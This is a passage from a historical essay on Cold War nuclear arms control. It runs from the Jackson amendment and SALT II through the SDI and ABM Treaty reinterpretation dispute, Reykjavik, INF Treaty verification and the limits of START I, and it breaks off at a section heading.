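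Soviet officers drew a similar conclusion about the United States. In interviews described in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, they recalled seeing in satellite photographs that American silos were poorly protected and close together. They reasoned that missiles so easy to destroy must be intended for a first strike. Each country thus treated the other's land-based missiles as evidence of aggressive plans, though Podvig found nothing in the Soviet documents to suggest that a first strike was a goal.

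### The Jackson amendment and Vladivostok

Many senators disliked the higher launcher limits that the Interim Agreement gave the Soviet Union. In September 1972 Congress approved the agreement with an amendment by Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state. The amendment urged the president to seek a later treaty that would not limit American intercontinental forces to lower levels than Soviet ones. It did not bind the president, but any new treaty needed the support of two-thirds of the Senate.

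Kissinger was by then more worried about MIRVs than about launchers. In March 1973 he told Alexis Johnson, who led the American delegation to the new talks, that equal numbers of equally good MIRVs would make it "a first strike world again". One of his advisers asked what purpose the talks served if they could not control MIRVs. But the United States had already deployed its own MIRVs and had little to offer in exchange for Soviet restraint.

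In May 1973, before Soviet tests had begun, Kissinger proposed a freeze that would have barred the Soviet Union from testing MIRVs on land-based missiles for the rest of the Interim Agreement. Brezhnev refused because the United States would have kept the MIRVs it had. Kissinger said privately that the American position was "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". In March 1974 he offered a trade in which the Soviet Union would have more launchers and the United States more MIRVed missiles. Brezhnev insisted on equal numbers of MIRVed missiles, and a treaty with a larger Soviet total would have gone against Jackson's amendment in any case.

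In November 1974 Brezhnev and the new American president, Gerald Ford, met at Vladivostok and agreed that each country could have up to 2,400 delivery vehicles (ICBM launchers, SLBM launchers and heavy bombers), of which up to 1,320 could have MIRVs. Brezhnev also dropped the Soviet demand for compensation for American aircraft based in Europe. His reasons remain unclear, but Kieninger thinks he may have wanted to help Ford against the critics of détente.

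The ceilings met Jackson's demand for equality but were high enough to require few cuts and leave plenty of room for more warheads. Lambeth (1975), in *The Evolving Soviet Strategic Threat*, estimated that the Soviet Union could put as many as 7,800 warheads on its ICBMs within these limits. The equal numbers did not satisfy critics in the United States, because Soviet missiles kept their advantage in throw-weight. The two governments also disagreed on whether to count the Soviet Backfire bomber and how to count American cruise missiles. Ford chose not to press for a treaty before the 1976 election.

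### What SALT II limited

Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty in Vienna on 18 June 1979. The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* reproduces the treaty and the figures each government declared that day. The totals here are sums of those figures.

| | Limit | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| All delivery vehicles | 2,400, falling to 2,250 in 1981 | 2,283 | 2,504 |
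| MIRVed missiles and bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 | 1,049 | 752 |
| MIRVed missiles | 1,200 | 1,046 | 752 |
| MIRVed ICBMs | 820 | 550 | 608 |

The Soviet Union would have had to give up 254 delivery vehicles and the United States only 33. The US total included the old B-52s stored in Arizona. Both countries could have added MIRVs. The Soviet Union, for instance, had room for 212 more MIRVed ICBMs.

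SALT II, unlike the earlier agreement, limited the warheads on each missile. Neither country could test or deploy an existing type of ICBM with more warheads than that type had carried in tests by 1 May 1979. The largest Soviet missile, the SS-18, could therefore have no more than ten. The United States had tested the Minuteman III with seven warheads but promised to keep to three. Each country could introduce one new type of light ICBM with no more than ten warheads. The limit for a submarine missile was fourteen.

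Together, these terms limited each country to 8,200 warheads on its MIRVed ICBMs (820 missiles with ten warheads apiece), though the treaty did not state this number, which was well above what either country had. The limits per missile mattered more for the future. In April 1979 Harold Brown, by then Carter's defense secretary, said the Soviet Union could put up to 40 warheads on each of its largest missiles without the treaty, according to the NZPA news agency report *'Pact will save cash'*. On about 300 missiles, that would have meant 12,000 warheads instead of 3,000.

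The negotiators closed several ways around the caps. A MIRVed missile releases its warheads from a small powered stage that changes course before each release. Engineers could have tested this stage with ten warheads while practising extra releases, then deployed it with fourteen. SALT II therefore counted every release manoeuvre in a test against the limit, even if the missile released nothing. It also prohibited warheads lighter than those already tested on the same missile, since lighter warheads would have made room for more.

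Satellites could not show how many warheads were on a missile in its silo, so the treaty relied on a counting rule. If a country had ever tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed. The rule also covered launchers, so every silo of a type built for a MIRVed missile counted, whatever it held. About 30 SS-18s carried a single very large warhead, but they counted as MIRVed because other SS-18s had flown with ten. The rule overstated the number of MIRVed missiles, but analysts could apply it using satellite photographs. Under the rule, neither country could claim that a MIRVed missile held only one warhead and later add the rest.

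### Coded telemetry

During a test flight, a missile radios measurements of its performance, known as telemetry, to its engineers. American listening posts picked up Soviet telemetry, and analysts used it to work out how heavy a missile was and how many warheads it could release. The Soviet Union had begun to encrypt some of this telemetry.

Under SALT II each country could transmit telemetry however it liked, including in code, but could not deliberately deny it to the other side if this impeded verification. The rule was hard to enforce because a country that coded its signals could claim that they had nothing to do with the treaty. To dispute this, the other country would have had to explain which signals it needed, and so reveal what it had been able to intercept.

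### An unratified treaty

Carter sent SALT II to the Senate four days after signing it. On 3 January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, he asked the Senate to postpone its debate, and it never voted on the treaty. Brown still defended the treaty that month, telling Congress that it served American security "even more so when the Soviets are aggressive", as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Brown tells Congress why US needs new arms, and SALT*.

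The limits remained in use although the treaty was never ratified. Carter said in 1980 that the United States would comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar promise. Ronald Reagan, who had opposed the treaty as a candidate, said in May 1982 that he would do nothing to undercut it if Moscow showed equal restraint. The reductions to 2,250 delivery vehicles did not take place, because they depended on the treaty entering into force.

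In 1984 and 1985 Reagan accused the Soviet Union of breaking its promise. His administration objected to Soviet encryption of missile telemetry and to the SS-25, a mobile ICBM which it considered a second new type. Soviet officials called the SS-25 a modernised version of an older missile. Reagan still observed the limits until 26 May 1986, when he announced that the United States would base its forces on the Soviet threat and "not on standards contained in the SALT structure" (Atomic Archive, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*). The treaty would have expired at the end of 1985 even if the Senate had approved it.

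Podvig's figures suggest that the Soviet Union kept to at least one of the main limits. In 1986 it had 778 MIRVed ICBMs. The counting rule would have added the 30 single-warhead SS-18s and ten launchers for another MIRVed type, most of which held missiles meant to relay launch orders. The total would have been 818, two below the limit of 820.

### Did the limits on defence restrain offence?

In June 1972 Kissinger told Congress that by limiting missile defences the ABM Treaty "reduces the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems" (quoted in Burr). Opponents later cited this prediction against the treaty. In *Missile Defense Reckoning is Coming*, Dodge (2020) points out that the Soviet stockpile grew from about 15,000 warheads in 1972 to more than 40,000 in the mid-1980s. She argues that the treaty may have made the build-up worse, because it spared Moscow an expensive contest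 in missile defence, where the United States had better technology, and freed money for ICBMs.

Supporters of this view often cite Harold Brown, who told the House Budget Committee in 1979 that Soviet spending had shown no response to American restraint: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". Many of the former officials interviewed for *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, 2021) cited the remark. The study itself found no evidence that American restraint had ever led the Soviet Union to hold back in return.

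Brown was talking about military budgets, however, not the ABM Treaty. That same year he urged the Senate to approve SALT II, partly because it would stop the Soviet Union from putting more warheads on its largest missiles. He evidently thought a negotiated limit could achieve what unilateral restraint had not.

The stockpile totals also overstate the case against the treaty. They include short-range weapons and air-defence warheads, which had little to do with American missile defences. Soviet ICBM warheads account for only about 5,000 of an increase of more than 25,000. The American total shrank because the United States was retiring short-range weapons, but it was still adding MIRVs to its missiles, which were the weapons that mattered most. Even so, a fivefold increase in Soviet ICBM warheads was very far from what Kissinger had led Congress to expect.

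Supporters of the treaty reply that both arsenals would have grown even more if each country had faced a nationwide defence. Soviet missile defences in the 1960s, real and suspected, had been one of McNamara's reasons for ordering MIRVs, and Schlesinger recalled American studies of forces with 40,000 or 50,000 warheads. With the treaty in force, planners did not have to prepare for such a defence. This argument is plausible, but nobody can test it directly. The best available evidence is what drove the two build-ups, which the archives help explain.

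Podvig traces the Soviet build-up to a dispute in the late 1960s and early 1970s that participants called the "small civil war". One side wanted to keep the existing missiles, which were so vulnerable that they would have been useful only in a first strike. The other side, which won, wanted missiles that could survive an attack. The leadership decided to put MIRVed missiles in stronger silos and planned for 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads by the early 1980s. It chose three types of missile when one might have been enough, largely to satisfy the rival design bureaus and to reduce the cost of converting silos. The number of ICBM warheads in 1986 was within the planned range.

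American intelligence predicted in 1981–82 that the Soviet Union would have about 10,000 ICBM warheads by 1988 if it ignored SALT II. Podvig concludes that inertia in the military industry drove the Soviet programme and that internal factors, rather than treaties, may have set its limits. The Soviet Union stopped almost exactly at SALT II's limit on MIRVed ICBMs. The limit may have held it back, or Soviet negotiators may have secured a limit that suited their plans.

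Other studies reach similar conclusions. Trachtenberg and colleagues cite a 1995 study for the Pentagon, based partly on interviews with former Soviet officials. It found that the Soviet Union responded to American advances in technology, but that the needs of its defence industry largely determined how much it built. Trachtenberg and colleagues also cite a Pentagon history, completed in 1981 and covering the years to 1972, which rejects "sweeping generalizations about action-reaction cycles".

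These findings count against Kissinger's prediction, because a government that builds missiles to keep its factories busy will not stop when its rival gives up interceptors. The findings also weaken Dodge's claim that the treaty fed the build-up, since industrial interests and fear of an American first strike did so much to shape the plan. But they are consistent with the supporters' argument. Soviet planners wanted more warheads mainly so that enough would survive to retaliate, and they expected only about 300 of their ICBMs to survive. A large American defence would have threatened that small force and given them a strong reason to enlarge it.

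On the American side, Kieninger finds that Nixon and Kissinger hoped SALT would confine the competition to technology, where they expected to win, rather than stop it. He argues that the 1972 agreement encouraged the build-up by leaving MIRVs unrestricted. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) gives another reason why the United States kept modernising its weapons. American presidents had promised to defend their allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary, and allied governments worried that a treaty with Moscow would weaken that promise. New weapons reassured these governments and made them less likely to build their own, and also won over sceptics in Washington. On this account, some of the weapons that strategists considered destabilising helped secure political support for the treaties.

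## 1983–1989: the Strategic Defense Initiative and the dispute over the ABM Treaty

On 23 March 1983 Ronald Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His speech, reprinted as *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (Reagan, 1983), proposed a long research programme into defences that could destroy Soviet missiles before they reached the United States or its allies. The programme became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. Reagan thought the task might take until the end of the century or longer. He conceded that a country with both missile defences and offensive weapons could appear aggressive, which had been the main objection to missile defence in the 1960s. He also promised to respect the ABM Treaty, although it prohibited the nationwide defence he hoped to build.

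### Why the defence had to be in space

Safeguard's interceptors would have attacked warheads after the missile had released them, when decoys could be flying alongside. SDI's planners wanted to start attacking missiles in the boost phase, the few minutes when their engines are burning. A missile is easy to see then and still carries all its warheads, so one successful shot at an SS-18 would stop ten warheads. Further layers would attack the stage that releases the warheads, the warheads in space, and any that re-entered the atmosphere.

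In a hypothetical attack by 10,000 warheads, a single layer of defense that stopped 70 per cent would let 3,000 through. Four layers that each stopped 70 per cent of the warheads reaching them would let only 81 through (10,000 × 0.3⁴). But this assumes that the layers fail independently. If they all relied on the same satellites to find their targets, an attacker could defeat all four at once by destroying the satellites.

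Soviet missiles would be in their boost phase over or near Soviet territory, far from any interceptor on American soil. To reach them in time, a weapon had to be in orbit already or go up at the first warning. A paper from the 1980s, released by the Nautilus Institute (2012), lists four space-based technologies under study: lasers, particle beams, missiles and rail guns, which fire projectiles electromagnetically. It gives a projected cost of $26 billion for the first six years. Article V of the treaty banned the development, testing and deployment of ABM components in space, so it applied to the space-based layer that distinguished SDI from Safeguard.

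### Nitze's criteria

By 1985 Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the ABM Treaty, was chief arms control adviser to Secretary of State George Shultz. In a speech in Philadelphia on 20 February, summarised in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, he set out a "strategic concept" for reconciling SDI with arms control. The two countries would make deep cuts in offensive weapons over ten years, gradually come to rely on non-nuclear defences, and perhaps eventually eliminate nuclear weapons. Donald Brennan had proposed a similar shift from offence to defence in 1969.

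Nitze also said that the United States should deploy a defence only if it worked, was survivable and was "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that the United States could expand it for less than the Soviet Union would spend to overcome the expansion. The White House directive *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative* (May 1985) adopted and explained the survivability and cost conditions. A defence that could not survive an attack would give the Soviet Union a reason to strike it first in a crisis. If extra warheads were cheaper than the defences needed to stop them, the Soviet Union would build more warheads. The cost condition was hard to meet because cheap decoys could multiply the number of interceptors needed for each warhead.

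Some of SDI's supporters thought Nitze had set the conditions to stop the programme. Daniel Graham, a retired general who campaigned for missile defence, said they were "put in to kill" its prospects. General William Burns, who had worked with Nitze, replied that the conditions would only prevent early deployment of something nobody yet understood. *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter of the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*, reports both views. In practice the conditions did count against early deployment. When enthusiasts proposed to begin building in the 1990s, Nitze found no persuasive evidence that a worthwhile system could be ready to deploy by 1994.

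### What the physicists found

The American Physical Society, the main professional body for American physicists, published the most detailed public assessment of the beam weapons in April 1987. *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology*, by Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis, compared the performance of existing devices with what a defence would need. The three worked with a group that included scientists from universities, industry, and military and weapons laboratories.

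| Weapon | How it works | Position in 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical laser | A chemical reaction supplies the energy for the beam | Power had to rise at least 100-fold for one type and 100,000-fold for another |
| Excimer laser | Electrons excite a gas, which emits ultraviolet light | Pulses had to carry 10,000 times more energy |
| Free-electron laser | Fast electrons emit light as they pass through alternating magnetic fields | Peak power had to rise 100,000-fold or more at the wavelength required |
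| X-ray laser | A nuclear explosion supplies the energy | Demonstrated, but with no proven military use |
| Neutral particle beam | An accelerator fires hydrogen atoms | Voltage and the share of time in operation each had to rise 100-fold |

Aiming, tracking and power supplies needed similar improvements at the same time. The group did not conclude that such weapons were impossible, but it estimated that even in the best circumstances scientists would need "a decade or more of intensive research" before anyone could make an informed decision about whether they would work and survive.

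The group left out costs, but two of its findings were relevant to Nitze's criteria. It doubted that expensive equipment in orbit would survive an attack. It also thought that countermeasures, including attacks on the weapons themselves, might be easier and cheaper for the Soviet Union to develop than the defence would be for the United States.

Gregory Canavan of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory published a much more optimistic 70-page paper. In *Debate on APS Directed Energy Weapons Study* (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, 1987), he challenged the study on ten technical points and its chairmen answered each one. By the time the study appeared, it had less bearing on SDI's immediate plans. George Pake, who led the society's review of the report, noted in Physics Today that the programme had turned to weapons that destroy missiles by colliding with them, which the study group had not examined.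 Lasers and particle beams would mainly help to tell warheads from decoys. According to the introduction to a reprint of Reagan's speech, *Address to the Nation on Defense and National Security* (Reagan, 1983), the United States had spent more than $60 billion on SDI by the end of the century without producing an operable system.

### How the administration reinterpreted the treaty

Until 1985 the American government read Article V as a ban on testing any ABM weapon in space, whatever its technology. Early that year Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary and a strong supporter of SDI, hired Philip Kunsberg, a former New York prosecutor, to reassess the treaty. Kunsberg concluded that it did not prohibit developing and testing defenses based on "other physical principles", such as lasers. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, also came to support this broad reading.

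The broad reading began with Article II, which defined an ABM system as a system to counter strategic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. Sofaer argued that this list limited the definition to those three components. On his reading, Article V banned only space-based versions of them, and only Agreed Statement D applied to lasers. Statement D provided for discussions if new kinds of system were "created in the future", and both countries agreed that creating a system could include developing and testing it. Sofaer added that Statement D would have been unnecessary if the articles already covered new technologies.

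Defenders of the narrow reading replied that the word "currently" made the list an example of 1972 technology. Statement D referred to the future devices as "ABM systems" and "components", the same words Article V used for what it banned in space. The statement still had a purpose, because it prevented either country from deploying a laser at a permitted land site, where the treaty allowed development and testing.

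Nitze had supported the narrow reading as recently as that spring. He changed his mind about the law after reading a classified history of the negotiations, but at a meeting on 4 October he advised against announcing a new interpretation. Two days later Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, said on television that the treaty "approved and authorized" testing and development of systems based on new physical concepts.

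The next day, Nitze wrote in a memorandum to McFarlane, *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (Nitze), that the legal question was ambiguous, and he warned against an unnecessary quarrel with Congress and the allies. He added that the existing plans for SDI fitted within the narrow reading even if Congress funded them in full. Reagan settled on a compromise on 11 October. In the White House's *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (1985), he called the broad reading "fully justified" but kept the programme within the narrow one. He acknowledged that this would make the research slower and more expensive.

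### What the records showed

Both sides of the dispute could cite the negotiating record. Burr shows that in August 1971 Nixon told the American delegation to seek a ban on the development and testing of all mobile and space-based ABM systems, including future ones. David Packard, the deputy defense secretary, supported limits on future technologies, which the Joint Chiefs had opposed. On 15 September Viktor Karpov, a Soviet negotiator, agreed with Sidney Graybeal that the Soviet draft of Article V covered "any type of present or future components". In December Raymond Garthoff proposed the word "currently" to his Soviet counterparts because there might be future systems, and they accepted it.

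Sofaer based his case on the Soviet delegation's resistance to an American proposal to ban the deployment of new technologies even at permitted sites. Senator Pete Wilson, a California Republican who had read the secret record, thought the American negotiators had tried to obtain the narrow reading, failed, and then told the Senate that they had succeeded. Nixon had also made the record harder to interpret by forbidding the American delegation to discuss future systems in detail, because the United States was secretly working on land-based lasers.

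The Senate record was much clearer. In 1972 Melvin Laird had told senators in writing that the treaty banned the development and testing of space-based systems but allowed work on fixed land-based lasers. James Buckley, one of the two senators who voted against the treaty, did so partly because it would prevent the United States from testing a laser in space.

Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, published a three-part review in March 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy* reports that he could not find a single statement in the ratification debate that explicitly supported the broad reading. Sofaer conceded that his own study of that debate had been "incomplete". Nunn also rejected the administration's account of how the two governments had applied the treaty since 1972. For example, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the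 head of the Soviet General Staff, had written in *Pravda* in June 1985, months before McFarlane's announcement, that Article V banned the testing of space-based lasers.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *ABM Review Wrong on All Counts, Nunn Says*, Nunn acknowledged "some ambiguities" in the negotiating record but found substantial evidence that Moscow had accepted the ban. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* maintained that the negotiating and ratification records both supported the broad reading, and that this reading would make research faster and cheaper. Reagan gave a similar practical reason at a press conference, saying that the narrow reading could "interfere with and set us back". Such concerns explain why the administration wanted to change the interpretation, but they are not evidence of what the two countries agreed in 1972. The case for the narrow reading is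 much stronger on that question.

The dispute also concerned the Senate's power over treaties. If a president could later discard what officials had told senators before a vote, the Senate could not know what it was approving. The Christian Science Monitor's *Nunn's shadow looms over Reagan arms plans* reports that Nunn warned he would oppose the treaty on intermediate-range missiles unless the administration gave way. In late 1987 Congress barred SDI tests that went beyond the narrow reading. The Clinton administration formally restored that reading in 1993.

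### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty while loosening its own reading of it. In 1983 American satellites detected a large phased-array radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. It was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory, although Article VI allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's edge, facing outward. According to an August 1987 document from the CIA's files, the other large Soviet radars met this condition.

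The location mattered because a radar in the interior might help guide interceptors. In a directive of May 1985, the White House argued that this one would make it easier for the Soviet Union to deploy a nationwide defence. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space, a purpose the treaty exempted from its rules on location.

As Nitze pointed out to McFarlane, this defence depended on the same kind of argument as the broad reading. The exemption for space-tracking radars had no conditions, so to show that Krasnoyarsk was a violation, the United States had to interpret the exemption in light of the treaty's general purpose. American officials would weaken their case by insisting on reading Statement D in isolation from Article V.

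American congressmen visited the unfinished Krasnoyarsk radar in September 1987. For the treaty's third five-year review, in August 1988, the State Department's *ABM Treaty Review* instructed the American delegation to seek the dismantling of the radar and of other radar equipment at Gomel. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar violated the treaty, and the government later dismantled it. According to later Russian accounts, it was an early-warning radar meant to close a gap in coverage, and planners put it at Krasnoyarsk because a lawful site in the far north would have cost more.

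The negotiators of 1972 had relied on large radars being slow to build and easy to see, and the United States did find this one years before it could have worked, with plenty of time to respond. Getting rid of it was much harder. The Standing Consultative Commission could not order the Soviet Union to stop building, and Moscow took six years to admit the violation.

### The offers at Reykjavik

In January 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev, Soviet leader since March 1985, proposed eliminating all nuclear weapons by 2000. In a letter of 25 July 1986, Reagan offered to limit work on defences to research, development and testing for five years. After that, a country that wanted to deploy a defence would have to offer to share its benefits, provided both countries agreed to eliminate their offensive ballistic missiles. If they could not agree on terms within two years, either could deploy a defence on six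 months' notice.

The two leaders met in Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October 1986. Nitze and Akhromeyev negotiated through the first night and settled several questions about offensive weapons. Akhromeyev left to confer with Gorbachev and returned at 3 a.m. to agree that both countries should reduce to equal ceilings rather than make equal cuts, which would have left the Soviet Union ahead. By the last session the leaders were discussing much larger reductions.

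| | American offer | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty | None for ten years | None for ten years |
| First five years | Halve strategic offensive weapons | Halve strategic offensive weapons |
| Next five years | Eliminate all offensive ballistic missiles | Eliminate all strategic offensive weapons |
| Work on defences during the ten years | Research, development and testing that the treaty permitted | The same, but with space-based components tested only in laboratories |
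| After ten years | Either country free to deploy defences | Further negotiations |

The difference over which weapons to eliminate mattered because the American offer would have spared bombers and cruise missiles, where the United States was strong. Reagan and Gorbachev then discussed eliminating all nuclear weapons, but the summit ended without an agreement because Gorbachev insisted on restricting SDI testing to laboratories and Reagan refused.

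Neither offer clearly restored the bargain of 1972. The American wording left open what the treaty permitted, and Reagan had endorsed the broad reading. Gorbachev's laboratory rule was tighter than the narrow reading as the United States applied it, and would have prohibited experiments like Delta 180. In that experiment, a month before the summit, the United States had intercepted a target in orbit. Nitze explains in the memorandum *Broad Interpretation* that the planners had designed Delta 180 to comply with the narrow reading.

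Within days Karpov suggested that Moscow could accept the narrow reading if Washington would abide by it, according to the CIA's *Paper Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency*. Soviet officials also implied that the limits on testing were open to discussion. The dispute at Reykjavik may therefore have been easier to settle than it seemed. The physicists' estimate of a decade of research suggests that a ten-year delay would have harmed the laser programme less than Reagan feared, though it would have hampered the interceptors that were closer to use.

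Even with a compromise on testing, either country might have been unable to carry out the larger plan. An account of a later Joint Chiefs study, in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988*, describes the cost of adapting American forces to such proposals as "enormous and really quite unachievable". Among other things, the United States would have needed much stronger defences against Soviet bombers.

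### Moscow separates offence from defence

At Reykjavik, Gorbachev had presented his offers as a package. He would not reduce intermediate-range missiles, on which the two sides were close to agreement, unless Reagan accepted limits on SDI. In February 1987 he dropped this condition, and the two leaders signed the INF Treaty that December.

Talks on strategic weapons remained tied to defence for longer, and both governments used the connection. In a memorandum quoted in the State Department's account of spring 1987, Nitze described the American position on defences as contingent on Soviet agreement to strategic cuts, while Moscow was trying to break this link. The Soviet Union would not conclude a strategic treaty without agreement on what the ABM Treaty meant. It dropped that demand in September 1989, which removed a major obstacle to the cuts of the early 1990s, but it still warned that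 it might leave a strategic treaty if the United States violated the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty.

Supporters of SDI credit it with bringing the Soviet Union back to negotiations in 1985 and persuading it to offer deep cuts. Soviet negotiators did take it seriously, pressing from the opening round for a ban on "space-strike arms". Like Safeguard, SDI was an unfinished defence that gave the United States leverage. Nixon had been willing to trade Safeguard away, but Reagan refused to trade SDI. Critics had expected this to prevent an agreement. The Heritage Foundation's *Strategic Defense* (1985) quotes Senator John Kerry as saying that "you cannot have SDI and arms control at the same time."

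Kerry's prediction was wrong in the long run, but the sequence of events supports the view that SDI delayed the agreements. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev rejected cuts he was otherwise prepared to make because of SDI, and the treaties followed only after he stopped demanding limits on it. It is harder to show that SDI produced the concessions, because Gorbachev also wanted better relations with the West and lower military spending, and he might have offered cuts without it.

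Gorbachev's reasons for separating arms cuts from SDI also count against the idea that fear of SDI drove him to make concessions. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, recently released from internal exile, argued in Moscow in February 1987 that the Soviet Union could overcome a space defence cheaply and should not hold up cuts because of it. Soviet officials had earlier told the Americans that SDI would force them to build more missiles. Once they expected it to be less effective, or at least much further off, they could reduce their forces without first stopping the research. Moscow was giving up its demand for a new agreement on defences, but the ABM Treaty still barred deployment and Congress had limited the tests.

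## 1985–1993: the first treaties to cap and cut warheads

While the argument over SDI dominated the summits, American and Soviet negotiators worked out a different kind of treaty on offensive weapons. SALT had mainly limited launchers, and the number of Soviet ICBM warheads grew fivefold while the number of silos hardly changed. The treaties of 1991 and 1993 limited warheads and required both countries to reduce them. The Washington Post reported in 1990 that Richard Burt, an American negotiator, had said the previous December that the SALT agreements had "actually permitted both sides to build up their arms".

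### Why the talks turned to warheads

Reagan set the new direction in a speech at Eureka College, Illinois, in May 1982, and the negotiations became the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START). The Congressional Research Service report *The START Proposal* describes his plan as having two phases. Each country would first reduce to 5,000 warheads on no more than 850 missiles, with at most 2,500 of the warheads on ICBMs. The two would then equalise their throw-weight. The administration reportedly wanted to set the ICBM ceiling at the American level, about 1,000 metric tons. Soviet ICBMs had a throw-weight of about 4,500 tons, so the Soviet Union would have had to give up more than three-quarters of it, while the United States would not have had to give up any.

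A limit on launchers favoured the country that could fit more warheads on each missile, while a limit on throw-weight would have fallen almost entirely on the large Soviet missiles. A limit on warheads came closer to measuring the damage an attack could do, but it did not account for the extra warheads a missile could carry, and it was harder to verify. Each country had about 7,500 missile warheads in 1982, and the Congressional Research Service (1982) pointed out that June that the negotiators would need to agree on how to count them.

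The American proposal also distinguished between fast and slow weapons. According to a December 1982 report by the Congressional Research Service, the plan limited missiles but not bombers because bombers take hours to arrive and are useful mainly for retaliation. It set a special ceiling for ICBMs because submarine missiles were then less able to destroy hardened targets. The report attributes the plan's two phases to bargaining within the administration, where the Joint Chiefs and the Defense Department seem to have preferred throw-weight as the measure.

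Moscow later accepted deep reductions and an equal overall ceiling on warheads, according to the Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Talks*. During a night session at Reykjavik in 1986, Nitze and Akhromeyev settled on limits of 1,600 delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads. In December 1987 the two governments agreed how many warheads to count for each existing type of missile.

Throw-weight remained in dispute. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records Akhromeyev confirming that the Soviet Union would cut its total by about half, but he planned to promise this in a unilateral statement. Nitze wanted a formal record, and the final treaty set a binding ceiling.

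### The INF Treaty and the first inspectors

The two countries first tried intrusive verification on shorter-range weapons. The INF Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987, required both countries to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By the 1991 deadline they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, about two-thirds of them Soviet. A complete ban is easier to verify than a ceiling, because a single missile found after the deadline proves a violation.

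Each government gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bases, then allowed inspectors in to check the list and watch the destruction. Inspectors also monitored one missile factory in each country around the clock, the Americans at Votkinsk, west of the Ural Mountains, and the Soviets at Magna, Utah. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that the two countries accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones, where the stakes were higher. By the time they signed START I, they had hosted each other's inspectors for three years.

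The most awkward technical problem was telling two Soviet mobile missiles apart. The treaty banned the intermediate-range SS-20, which carried three warheads, but allowed the SS-25, an ICBM that carried one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the two as externally identical. They were at least similar enough that an inspector looking at a closed launch canister might not know which missile was inside, so the Soviet Union could have hidden banned missiles among permitted ones.

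Inspectors solved the problem with a neutron detector. The plutonium in a warhead constantly gives off neutrons, some of which pass through the missile and its canister. Three warheads produce a different pattern of radiation from one, so inspectors could identify the missile without opening it or learning how its warheads worked. The method worked only on missiles fitted with warheads. Missiles at the factory gate had none, so the Americans relied on measurements and X-ray images there.

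### What START I limited

Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed START I in Moscow on 31 July 1991. The table shows the treaty's limits beside the totals each country declared for September 1990. Those totals come from the US government's commentary on the treaty, the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*.

| | Limit | United States, 1990 | Soviet Union, 1990 |
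|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers | 1,600 | 2,246 | 2,500 |
| Accountable warheads | 6,000 | 10,563 | 10,271 |
| Warheads on ballistic missiles | 4,900 | 8,210 | 9,416 |
| Warheads on heavy ICBMs | 1,540 | 0 | 3,080 |
| Warheads on mobile ICBMs | 1,100 | Below the limit | Below the limit |
| Missile throw-weight (metric tons) | 3,600 | 2,361 | 6,626 |

The countries had seven years to reach these levels after the treaty entered into force. Each could have no more than 9,150 accountable warheads after three years and 7,950 after five, so neither had to make all its cuts before seeing the other's. The treaty would last 15 years, and they could agree to extend it by five years at a time.

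The sub-limits steered each country towards weapons that strategists considered less dangerous. A country that wanted all 6,000 accountable warheads could put only 4,900 on ballistic missiles, which arrive within half an hour. The other 1,100 had to be on bombers.

The limit of 1,540 warheads on heavy ICBMs applied in practice only to the Soviet SS-18, the missile American planners most feared for its ability to destroy silos. The Soviet Union had to cut its force from 308 missiles to 154, and it promised in a separate letter to eliminate at least 22 launchers a year. The treaty also banned new types of heavy ICBM and any increase in the existing type's launch weight or throw-weight, but it allowed the Soviet Union to modernise its SS-18s.

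The limit on mobile ICBMs was instead meant to restrict the number of missiles that satellites might lose track of. Mobile missiles, like submarines, were hard to attack, but they were also hard to count. Each country could have up to 1,100 warheads on mobile ICBMs and, under a separate limit, 250 spare missiles of mobile types. The warhead ceiling allowed 1,100 single-warhead SS-25s or 110 of the ten-warhead SS-24s, which travelled by rail.

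The Heritage Foundation's *In Nuclear Arms Talks, Go Slow on START* objected that the cuts could make American land-based missiles more vulnerable. An attacker with 4,000 warheads facing 1,000 silos has four warheads for each silo, and still has four if both countries halve their forces. An equal reduction therefore makes silos no safer unless it also changes the kinds of missiles each country keeps. START I did this to some extent by halving the SS-18 force, but it left 154 of these missiles and allowed both countries to keep other MIRVed ICBMs.

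### How START I counted warheads

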